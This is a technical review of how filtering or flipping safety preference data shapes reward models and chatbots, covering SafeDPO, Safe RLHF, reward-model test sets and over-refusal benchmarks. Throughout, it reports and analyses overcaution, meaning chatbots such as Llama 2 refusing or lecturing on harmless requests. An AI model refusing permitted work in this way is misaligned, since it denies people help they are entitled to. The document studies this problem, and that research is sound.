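The same researchers trained a reward model to score safety alone, and for this they deliberately discarded pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. From the more than 300,000 comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, they kept the 51,166 that paired a safe response with an unsafe one. In preliminary runs, including the other pairs had lowered the reward model's performance on their own test set. When they inspected those pairs, the two responses often differed little in safety, so the labels looked like noise. They added 42,393 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and 20,034 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo's safety ratings of the two responses differed by at least three points out of five. The finished model ranked 72.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness test pairs correctly, close to the 74.7% for Meta's safety reward model.

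This makes sense for a model trained only to recognise unsafe text, because it can learn little from comparing two equally safe answers about tax returns. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the loss in performance, and their finding doesn't apply to a reward model that must also judge usefulness.

### Deleting and flipping the same pairs

A curator can also keep a suspect comparison and swap its winner and loser, as Elhassan and colleagues did with clinicians' contradictory votes. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared this with deletion using PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 ways to clean preference data. Their most successful method flagged a pair if more than half of six public reward models scored the loser above the winner. They either deleted or flipped the flagged pairs and trained Llama3-8B on the result. The table gives the average score that a separate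 reward model assigned to the trained model's answers.

| Dataset | Uncleaned | Flagged pairs deleted | Flagged pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deletion did better than flipping on all four datasets, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it also improved the other four base models that Yeh and Li tried. They attribute the difference to the content of the flagged pairs. Many of the 50 they read from HelpSteer2 had prompts that no response could answer well, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Flipping the label on such a pair leaves it just as uninformative. Flipping also fails when both responses are harmful or when the original label was correct.

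The PKU-SafeRLHF figures are hard to trust in detail. When Yeh and Li deleted only the pairs that all six reward models had flagged, the score fell to 3.27, yet deleting a larger set that included all of those pairs raised the score to 8.48. The chatbot that scored 3.27 also did not appear to have collapsed when GPT-4o judged it, since it won or tied 52.5% of comparisons with the chatbot trained on the uncleaned data. The scores may vary a good deal from one training run to the next.

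The jury is also a poor proxy for a safety filter, because it flags any vote that conflicts with the reward models' scores, whether or not safety is involved. Another reward model then scores the outcome. If reward models share a bias towards certain answers, deleting the votes that go against that bias will raise the score even where those votes reflected the annotators' real preferences.

The two sets of labels that Lyu and Rahmani trained on give a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in the winners of 65 of the 465 pairs. The chatbot refused 45.2% of the harmless prompts before any training, 43.8% after training with the original labels and 40.8% after training with the corrected ones. Changing a seventh of the labels lowered the refusal rate by a further 3 percentage points, about twice the 1.4-point drop from training with the original labels. However, the changes made the reading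 of each prompt consistent and were not designed to favour the safe response.

### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, made flipping the basis of a training method. It starts from comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response and adds a safety label for each response. If the winner is unsafe and the loser safe, SafeDPO swaps them. It then trains the chatbot by direct preference optimisation with a margin m in the loss for every mixed pair,

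loss = −log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the chatbot's implicit reward gap between the safe and the unsafe response. For matched pairs the margin is zero. The safe-first baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* orders mixed pairs in the same way.

Flipping and deletion both produce data in which the safe response wins every mixed pair, so no finite gap fits either dataset best. Flipping keeps more comparisons, so it pushes the gap up harder. In Group B of the running example, the unsafe answer is 3 units more useful and only 119 of 1,000 annotators preferred the safe one. Deletion keeps only those 119 comparisons, while flipping keeps all 1,000. At a gap of zero, the original votes would push the gap down with a total force of 381. The votes push it up with a force of 60 after deletion and 500 after flipping.

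If the target is a policy under which a safe answer always wins, flipping is clearly better than deletion, because its labels are correct and the contested questions keep their original share of the data. If the target is what people prefer, flipping adds 881 false votes, while deletion would have removed the true ones. Flipping also distorts the usefulness weight. The table repeats the earlier calculation, in which 1,000 matched pairs give the correct weight of 1 and training stops when the safety weight b reaches a given value.

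| | b = 3 | b = 6 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness weight after deletion | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Usefulness weight after flipping | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Predicted safe wins in Group B after deletion | 77% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Predicted safe wins in Group B after flipping | 93% | 98% | 99.9% |

After short training with the flipped votes, the reward model's scores barely depend on usefulness, even between two safe answers. Each flipped vote records the much less useful answer as the preferred one, and there are eight times as many votes of this kind as after deletion.

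Kim and colleagues report that almost 100% of responses were safe, and they acknowledge that this strictness makes the chatbot more conservative. On a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons drawn from PKU-SafeRLHF, they found helpfulness competitive with other methods, and the approach worked for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their ablations indicate that the margin improves safety without changing the theoretical optimum, as one would expect, since the best gap is infinite with or without a margin.

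### Where the safety margin comes from

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, criticise SafeDPO for adding the margin as a heuristic rather than deriving it from the training objective. They derive it by assuming that the true objective is helpfulness minus a fixed penalty m for every unsafe response. The loss that recovers the best chatbot under this objective is then exactly SafeDPO's, applied to the original helpfulness votes.

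The derivation has a consequence that matters for reversed comparisons. With the votes left as they were, a comparison won by the unsafe response has the loss −log σ(m − Δ), which stops the gap from growing for ever. If h is the log-odds of the original votes in favour of the safe response, the best gap is

Δ = h + m.

The chatbot learns what people found helpful and adds a stated bonus for safety. If the helpfulness votes in the two groups have log-odds of 1 and −2, a bonus of 1.5 gives gaps of 2.5 and −0.5, and a bonus of 3 gives gaps of 4 and 1. Anyone can see the size of the bonus and dispute it. This version needs every reversed comparison, because the helpfulness score h is estimated from votes in both directions.

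Nguyen and colleagues found that a large penalty makes training unstable, so in practice they instead swap the winner and loser in reversed comparisons, as SafeDPO does, and drop pairs with two unsafe responses. This removes the finite gap again. Their proof that the method finds the best safe chatbot applies to the original votes, and the swapped data approximate that setting only when the intended penalty is so large that a safe response always beats an unsafe one.

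They also argue that SafeDPO's logistic loss gives too little weight to mixed pairs in which the chatbot still strongly favours the unsafe response, and they replace it with losses that give these pairs more weight. In their tests on Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), the new method beat SafeDPO and three other baselines on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The method's advantage depends on careful tuning. On the smaller model, harmlessness improved little at low penalties and was best at m = 30. At 40 and above, the chatbot became less helpful without becoming safer. Putting too much extra weight on mixed pairs made both helpfulness and harmlessness scores collapse. Nguyen and colleagues infer from this that pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser are not enough, and that matched pairs help to preserve helpfulness. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect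 because they did no runs without the matched pairs.

The published settings also suggest that the matched pairs had less influence than intended. Under the paper's formula, when m is 30, a mixed pair has a weight of about 10¹⁵ at the start of training, compared with 0.5 for a matched pair. A cap limits the size of each update, but if the code follows the formula, the mixed pairs would still determine the direction of almost every early update.

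Another remedy is to change the loss so that one-sided data no longer push the gap towards infinity. *Suan* (2026), a paper on direct preference training for safety, explains that *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) does this. IPO uses a squared penalty that pulls the gap towards a fixed target T. If a share p of votes favours the safe response, the best gap under this loss is T(2p − 1). For the sleeping-pill question, where p is 0.7, the best gap is 0.4T with all the votes. For Group B, it is −0.76T. After either deletion or flipping, it is T in both cases. IPO therefore limits how far the filter can exaggerate a preference but does not correct a ranking that the filter has reversed.

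### Scoring usefulness and safety separately

Curators delete reversed comparisons because a single score cannot record that the dosing schedule is both more helpful and more harmful than the other response. Training one model on helpfulness votes and another on harmfulness votes removes this conflict, so curators have no reason to discard either kind of vote.

*Safe RLHF* works this way. Its developers train a reward model on helpfulness and a *cost model* on harm, where a cost above zero means that a response is unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues describe the final training stage as a constrained problem: maximise the reward while keeping the cost at or below zero. The algorithm turns this into a single score,

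reward − λ × cost,

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training, raising it when the chatbot's answers cost too much and lowering it when they don't.

Suppose the dosing schedule's reward is 3 higher than the referral's, and their costs are 1 and −1 respectively. The schedule's score minus the referral's is then 3 − 2λ, so the schedule scores higher only if λ is below 1.5. No annotator chose that threshold, and λ depends on the costs of the chatbot's answers across all the training prompts. Adding more requests for bomb instructions could therefore raise λ and change the answer about sleeping pills.

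If the constraint holds strictly for every prompt, no amount of usefulness can make an unsafe answer acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues cite the SafeDPO team's result that, under mild assumptions, the strict constraint leads to the same chatbot as an infinitely large safety penalty. Separate scoring therefore does not by itself produce a more permissive chatbot than flipping. Its advantage is that it keeps the helpfulness votes, so a developer can measure how much the safety rule reduces usefulness on each topic and can loosen the rule later without collecting new data. Meta's separate reward models for Llama 2 lacked part of this advantage because the team still removed reversed comparisons from the safety data.

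Zhang and colleagues tested Beaver-7B, a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF, on 24,250 risky questions that they had generated, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to score the safety of the answers from 0 to 100. Beaver scored 77.5 overall, and Alpaca, which had no safety training, scored 56.7. The difference was 40 points on crime (76.7 against 37.0) but only 7 on medical, legal and financial advice (71.2 against 63.9). Separate scoring may not be the cause of either difference, because the two chatbots have different base models and Vicuna, which was trained only on conversations that users had shared, scored 77.7 overall. Nguyen and colleagues found that Safe RLHF and SafeDPO both made chatbots safer but less helpful than ordinary fine-tuning did.

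Some methods use reward and cost scores to decide which votes to flip. In constrained DPO, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers compute reward minus λ times cost for both responses and label the higher-scoring one the winner. A slightly risky but very useful answer can then keep its win, which it cannot under SafeDPO's rule. The labels still don't express uncertainty, so a pair whose combined scores differ by 0.1 counts as a clear win.

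OpenAI's 2025 safe-completions method multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores instead of subtracting one from the other. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A dosing schedule that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety gets 0.27, and a bare referral that scores 0.4 and 1.0 gets 0.40. An answer that explains why doses must come down slowly, lists the warning signs and says whom to call might score 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 0.63. Multiplying therefore favours an answer that is both fairly useful and fairly safe, which neither the annotator nor the filter could choose in the original pair. An empty refusal has a helpfulness score of zero, so its product is also zero, the same as for a completely unsafe answer.

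Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores assumes that doubling helpfulness exactly makes up for halving safety, at every level and on every topic. If the safety score can only be 0 or 1, the rule becomes a strict constraint again. Squaring the safety score would be stricter and just as easy to compute, and separate votes on helpfulness and harm cannot show which version people would accept. The scores can also be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani point out that safe-completion training still relies on a prompted language model to decide whether a response satisfies the rules, and that this decision is hard to inspect.

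A researcher could replace these assumptions with an estimate by using votes on which response is better overall, some of which are included in PKU-SafeRLHF. Fitting a model that predicts these votes from the differences in usefulness and harm between the two responses would show how much usefulness people will give up to avoid a given amount of harm. The fit needs some votes for the unsafe response and some for the safe one, so it fails if a curator has already removed every pair in which an unsafe response beat a safe one overall.

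## What tests of reward models and chatbots show

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they set aside before training, and count how often it scores the preferred response higher. If the filter has removed comparisons favouring the less safe response from this set too, the test cannot detect the bias, and a biased reward model can do better on it than an accurate one. Other tests measure whether a reward model ranks an answer above an unnecessary refusal, or how often a finished chatbot refuses harmless requests. Those results are more informative, but refusals have many possible causes besides the filter.

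### Accuracy on filtered comparisons

In the two-group example, most annotators preferred the safe answer in Group A and the unsafe answer in Group B. A reward model with the correct reward gaps ranks the safe answer first only in Group A, whereas one trained on filtered data ranks it first in both groups.

| Reward model | Accuracy on filtered mixed pairs | Accuracy on all mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
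| Correct gaps | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Trained on filtered data | 100% | 42.5% |

The accurate reward model loses points on the filtered test because the 119 comparisons left in Group B record the minority's votes. A developer who used this test to choose between the two reward models would pick the less accurate one.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations for testing. The exclusion rule appears to have applied to these too, because they came from the same batches as the training data and Meta reports accuracy for only three kinds of safety pair, none in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. The results below compare the standard loss with a version that adds an auxiliary loss to train the reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

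| Safety test set | Standard loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response preferred to an unsafe one | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Both responses safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both responses unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| All pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Unsafe responses with a score below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

If the test set had the same mix as the training data (18%, 47% and 35%), the three accuracies in the last column would average 64.7%, close to the reported 64.5%. Adding reversed comparisons at the 6.9% rate estimated from the clinicians' scores would lower the average to about 63.9%. The reported figure fits a filtered test set better, though a slightly different mix of pairs could account for either result.

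The 94.3% accuracy on filtered mixed pairs measures only how well the reward model recognises the safety label, not how well it predicts people's choices. On matched pairs, where the label doesn't help, accuracy was only 7 to 10 percentage points better than guessing.

The auxiliary loss barely changed the rankings but greatly improved the detection of unsafe responses. This makes sense because a safety label trains the level of each score, not just the difference between two scores. The ablation has no matching figure for safe responses that scored below 0.5, which matters because a reward model that scored everything below 0.5 would detect every unsafe response. The auxiliary loss also can't make up for deleted votes. It pushes safe scores up and unsafe scores down regardless of which response annotators preferred, so it tends to widen the reward gap further.

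To detect the bias, the developer would have to restore the reversed comparisons to the test set, then examine mixed pairs separately, topic by topic, and compare the predicted share of safe wins with the actual share. In Group B, the predicted share could be 96% and the actual share 12%. Checking only overall accuracy would not be enough, because it would fall by less than one point in the calculation above.

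Two of Meta's other tests used data that had not been filtered this way. In one, three annotators rated individual answers on a seven-point scale, and average reward rose with the rating. This test had no comparisons to drop, but an average over many topics can rise smoothly even if the reward model misranks answers on a few of them. The other was the helpfulness test set, which had no safety labels to filter by. The safety reward model ranked 56.2% of those pairs correctly, compared with 63.2% for the helpfulness model. The dropped comparisons might explain some of that difference, but so might the different guidelines that the two groups of annotators followed.

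### Benchmarks that prescribe the winner

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favour refusals only when a prompt is harmful. Its "should respond" set has 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For each one, GPT-4o wrote an informative answer, which should score higher, and a refusal, written under an instruction to be excessively cautious. The "should refuse" set has 284 harmful prompts, for which GPT-4o's refusal should score higher than a harmful answer from a model without safety training. A reward model that always favoured refusals would score 0% on the first set and 100% on the second, so reporting the results separately exposes a bias that a single safety score would partly hide.

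Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The middle column below covers only the harder "should respond" comparisons, in which the refusal is longer or more heavily formatted than the answer.

| Reward model | Should respond | Should respond, refusal has the richer style | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 89.6% | 98.3% |
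| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 77.6% | 65.8% | 97.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 75.5% | 53.5% | 97.6% |
| Tülu 13B, trained on HH-RLHF | 65.5% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| Tülu 13B, trained on Nectar | 61.6% | 23.6% | 84.6% |
| Tülu 13B, trained on StackExchange | 81.1% | 57.1% | 50.1% |
| Tülu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena | 66.0% | 31.4% | 47.3% |

The first three models, all from 2024, identified harmful answers almost perfectly but differed widely on unnecessary refusals. Skywork's training data included comparisons that favoured answering a harmless prompt over refusing it. This may explain its lead, although it differs from the other two models in many ways. Style accounts for some of the errors. For example, InternLM2 did little better than guessing when it compared a long refusal with a shorter answer.

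The four Tülu models can be compared more fairly, because their developers used the same base model and 60,000 comparisons from each dataset. The one trained on HH-RLHF was good at rejecting harmful answers but wrongly preferred about a third of the unnecessary refusals. HH-RLHF contains votes for less safe responses, so a reward model can acquire this preference without a one-sided filter. The training method also matters. Direct preference optimisation on the same data produced a model that scored 58.5% on "should respond" and 94.5% on "should refuse".

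More recent tests also set the right answer in advance. The rubrics in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) penalise any compliance with unsafe prompts and unnecessary refusals of safe ones. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use software tools. Its judge counts a refusal as justified if a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard supports it, and as over-refusal if the agent turned down a legitimate, safe action without such a reason.

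None of these tests measures how much usefulness outweighs a given amount of harm in a reward model's scores. Suppose the reward is usefulness plus a bonus b if the response is safe. In a "should respond" pair, both responses are safe, so the more useful one scores higher whatever b is. In a "should refuse" pair where the harmful answer is 3 units more useful, the refusal scores higher whenever b is above 3. Reward models with b = 4 and b = 10 would therefore both get 100% on such pairs. But if the dosing schedule for the sleeping pill is 5 units more useful than the cautious referral, the first model ranks the schedule higher and the second ranks the referral higher. One of these rankings must be the opposite of most annotators' preference, but the benchmark can't show which.

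To measure this trade-off, a tester could write a series of answers to the sleeping-pill question, from a bare referral to a complete schedule, and have annotators compare them. The tester would keep every vote, find where most people switch from preferring the safer answer to preferring the more useful one, and check whether the reward model switches at the same point. Repeating this for several topics would also show whether the reward model makes the same trade-off on every topic when people's trade-offs vary by topic.

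### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

While developing Llama 2, Meta measured false refusals, in which the chatbot refuses a legitimate request by citing irrelevant safety concerns. The team trained six versions of the chatbot on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between zero and about 100,000 safety examples, and used a classifier to count the false refusals. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, these rose with the amount of safety data from 1 case (0.006%) to 8 (0.05%). They were far more common on 210 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, where they rose from 15% to 27%.

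In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the released 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on their benchmark's 250 safe prompts, with and without its original system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message). They also tested a Mistral chatbot that its developers had deliberately left unmoderated, with and without a prompt asking for safe behaviour.

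| Chatbot | System prompt | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Original | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 | None | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Llama 2 did worst on questions whose stated context made them safe. With its system prompt, it fully refused 24 of 25 such questions and partly refused the other, often after identifying the question as one about a video game. Without the system prompt, it would explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft but not how to beat a partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to *lexical overfitting*, excessive sensitivity to particular words.

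Chatbots now handle prompts of this kind better, so researchers have built harder ones. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write harmless prompts that look dangerous and another judge whether they were in fact harmless. They kept a prompt only if at least one of a pool of chatbots refused it, and human annotators checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set. Of the 29 chatbots they tested, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered the most prompts, at 87.5%. Llama-3.1-405B fully answered 56.3%, and GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fully answered fewer than half.

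Requiring full answers is a demanding standard for ambiguous questions, so the researchers also counted responses that gave useful information but withheld anything risky. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 99.7% and Llama-3.1-405B's to 74.6%. The way they chose the prompts also inflates refusal rates. One group of models refused an average of 40.5% of *FalseReject* prompts and 12.1% of *XSTest* prompts. Neither figure estimates how often people meet a false refusal in everyday use.

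The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compares later commercial models on 166 requests that leading chatbots typically refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where refusals earn points. GPT-5 scored 11.3, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 15.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.2 and Grok 4 scored 51.3. Developers clearly set very different limits on what their models will answer. But the requests are not all harmless, so a low score may reflect a stricter policy rather than mistaken refusals.

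In 2026 research on open models, the effect of safety training on refusals of harmless prompts varied by method. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a model trained with a new safety method refused 1.86% of 913 difficult harmless prompts, compared with 1.33% for the Mistral-7B base model. The test counted a response as a refusal if its opening matched a stock refusal, so it could have missed unusually worded ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares safety training methods for models that reason before answering. R2D, an existing method, made them refuse most harmful requests but often many more benign ones too. SafeChain, also an existing method, reduced benign refusals but gave little protection against harmful requests. The paper's own method still caused some over-refusal.

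### Rival explanations for Llama 2's refusals

Meta used a one-sided filter and Llama 2 refused many harmless requests, but this does not show that the filter caused the refusals. By the earlier argument, the filter leads to over-refusal only if harmless answers are labelled unsafe or if too few of the matched pairs have a refusal as the less preferred response. At least four other features of Llama 2 could have caused the same behaviour.

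The system prompt accounts for a large part of Llama 2's refusals. Removing it cut full and partial refusals together from 59.6% to 29.6% without changing the chatbot's parameters. Adding safety instructions to the Mistral chatbot raised its total from 1.6% to 18.8% without changing any reward model. The filter can't explain either difference on its own, but it could have contributed to the 29.6% that remained or made Llama 2 more sensitive to its instructions.

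The amount of safety data also mattered. In Meta's experiment, adding more raised the chatbot's refusal rate on the alarming-sounding prompts from 15% to 27%, and nothing suggests that the exclusion rule changed between versions. But the rate with the least safety data was already more than half the rate with the most, so the amount cannot be the whole explanation.

Supervised training on written answers is a third possible cause. Before using any preferences, Meta trained Llama 2 on several thousand safe demonstrations, many of which would have been refusals. It also used *context distillation*, in which the chatbot answers a risky prompt under instructions to be responsible and is then trained on that answer with the instructions removed. Using this method on ordinary prompts increased false refusals. For example, the chatbot answered a question about why people think the user likes fried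 chicken with a lecture on stereotypes. Meta therefore restricted the method to adversarial prompts and kept an answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. A bias in that reward model could also have entered the chatbot this way.

Experiments on other models confirm that supervised training can cause over-refusal by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no prior safety training, on about 12,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. It refused outright 43% of the *FalseReject* test prompts. When they trained it on a reasoning dataset instead, it refused only 3%, but it also gave harmful answers to most of the dangerous requests in the safety tests. Neither run used a reward model or preference comparisons. However, the answers in the training data may have come from chatbots that had learned from preferences, so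 filtering of those chatbots' preference data could still have had some influence.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, propose a mechanism that works even if every label is correct. Suppose a training step teaches a chatbot to refuse a request for bomb instructions. The step also changes its answer to a harmless question about bombs in Minecraft, because both answers depend on the same parameters. For a small step of size η, the log-odds of refusing the harmless question change by approximately

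η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful.

Here g_harmful is the gradient for refusing the harmful request, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless one. The dot product measures how far two gradients point the same way. If learning to refuse the harmful request is more like learning to refuse the harmless one than learning to answer it, refusals spread to harmless requests. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had safety training, so the result does not show how much of Llama 2's original over-refusal arose this way.

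The remaining candidate explanation is the separate safety reward. Meta's safety annotators chose the *safest* response according to their guidelines, so they may well have preferred a refusal to a harmless answer. Because both responses are safe, the filter would have kept that comparison. One of Meta's examples fits this explanation. When asked what "sex in a pan" (a dessert) tastes like, one version of the chatbot gave a harmless but mistaken description of a savoury dish, and another refused. The safety reward model scored the answer 0.53 and the refusal 0.92. That is a gap of 2.3 on the logistic scale, which is equivalent to predicting that annotators would choose the refusal 91% of the time. The helpfulness model scored the answer higher, at 0.18 compared with 0.07 for the refusal.

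The tag attached to the prompt determined which of these scores guided the chatbot. If Meta had tagged the question as risky, the safety score would have favoured the refusal. Without a tag, the helpfulness score would have favoured the answer, because both safety scores were above the 0.15 threshold. A few chosen examples cannot show how often this happened, but they make the separate reward a plausible cause of over-refusal even when no votes were deleted. To address this problem, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a reward for harmless prompts that averages a general-purpose reward model's score and the verdict of a judge model that checks for refusals.

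### How to isolate the filter's effect

Each explanation predicts what should happen if a developer changes one feature of the training or deployment and leaves the others alone.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result for Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Remove it from the finished chatbot | Refusals fell from 59.6% to 29.6% |
| Amount of safety data | Vary the amount under the same exclusion rule | Refusals rose from 15% to 27% |
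| Supervised refusals | Measure refusals before any preference training | Meta reports none |
| Separate safety reward | Repeat the final training with the helpfulness score alone | Meta reports none |
| One-sided filter | Restore the reversed comparisons and retrain | Meta reports none |

The last experiment needs a control, because restoring comparisons also increases the amount of safety data. A researcher could train one safety reward model on the filtered comparisons and another on an equally large random sample of all the comparisons, then use each to train a copy of the same chatbot. If the filter causes over-refusal, the copy trained with the restored comparisons should refuse fewer harmless requests, especially on topics where harmless answers often carry unsafe labels. If the reward gaps shrink but refusals of harmless requests stay the same, the filter distorts the trade-off between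 usefulness and safety without causing over-refusal. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on Meta's data, but they could use HH-RLHF. By the earlier estimate, about 900 of the 49,388 pairs that Kumar and colleagues labelled are reversed comparisons.

Such an experiment should also include questions like the one about the sleeping pill, where the more useful answer carries some risk. Over-refusal benchmarks exclude these questions by design. A chatbot could answer every harmless prompt in *XSTest* and still withhold the dosing schedule far more often than annotators wanted. The near-zero over-refusal after training on PiKacHHU does not rule this out.

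Comparing refusal rates across chatbots can't replace these experiments. A developer that is very worried about safety may filter its comparisons, write more refusals into its supervised data and add a strict system prompt. Filtering would then correlate with over-refusal even if it didn't cause it. The comparison could also hide a real effect, because a developer that filters may notice the refusals and add pairs in which refusing a harmless request loses, as NVIDIA did. Model size and general ability don't explain the differences in refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between refusals and size, and Llama-3.2-1B fully answered 78.4% of their prompts while the far larger Llama-3.1-405B fully answered 56.3%. Most developers also don't publish their filtering rules, so researchers often can't tell which chatbots were trained on filtered comparisons.
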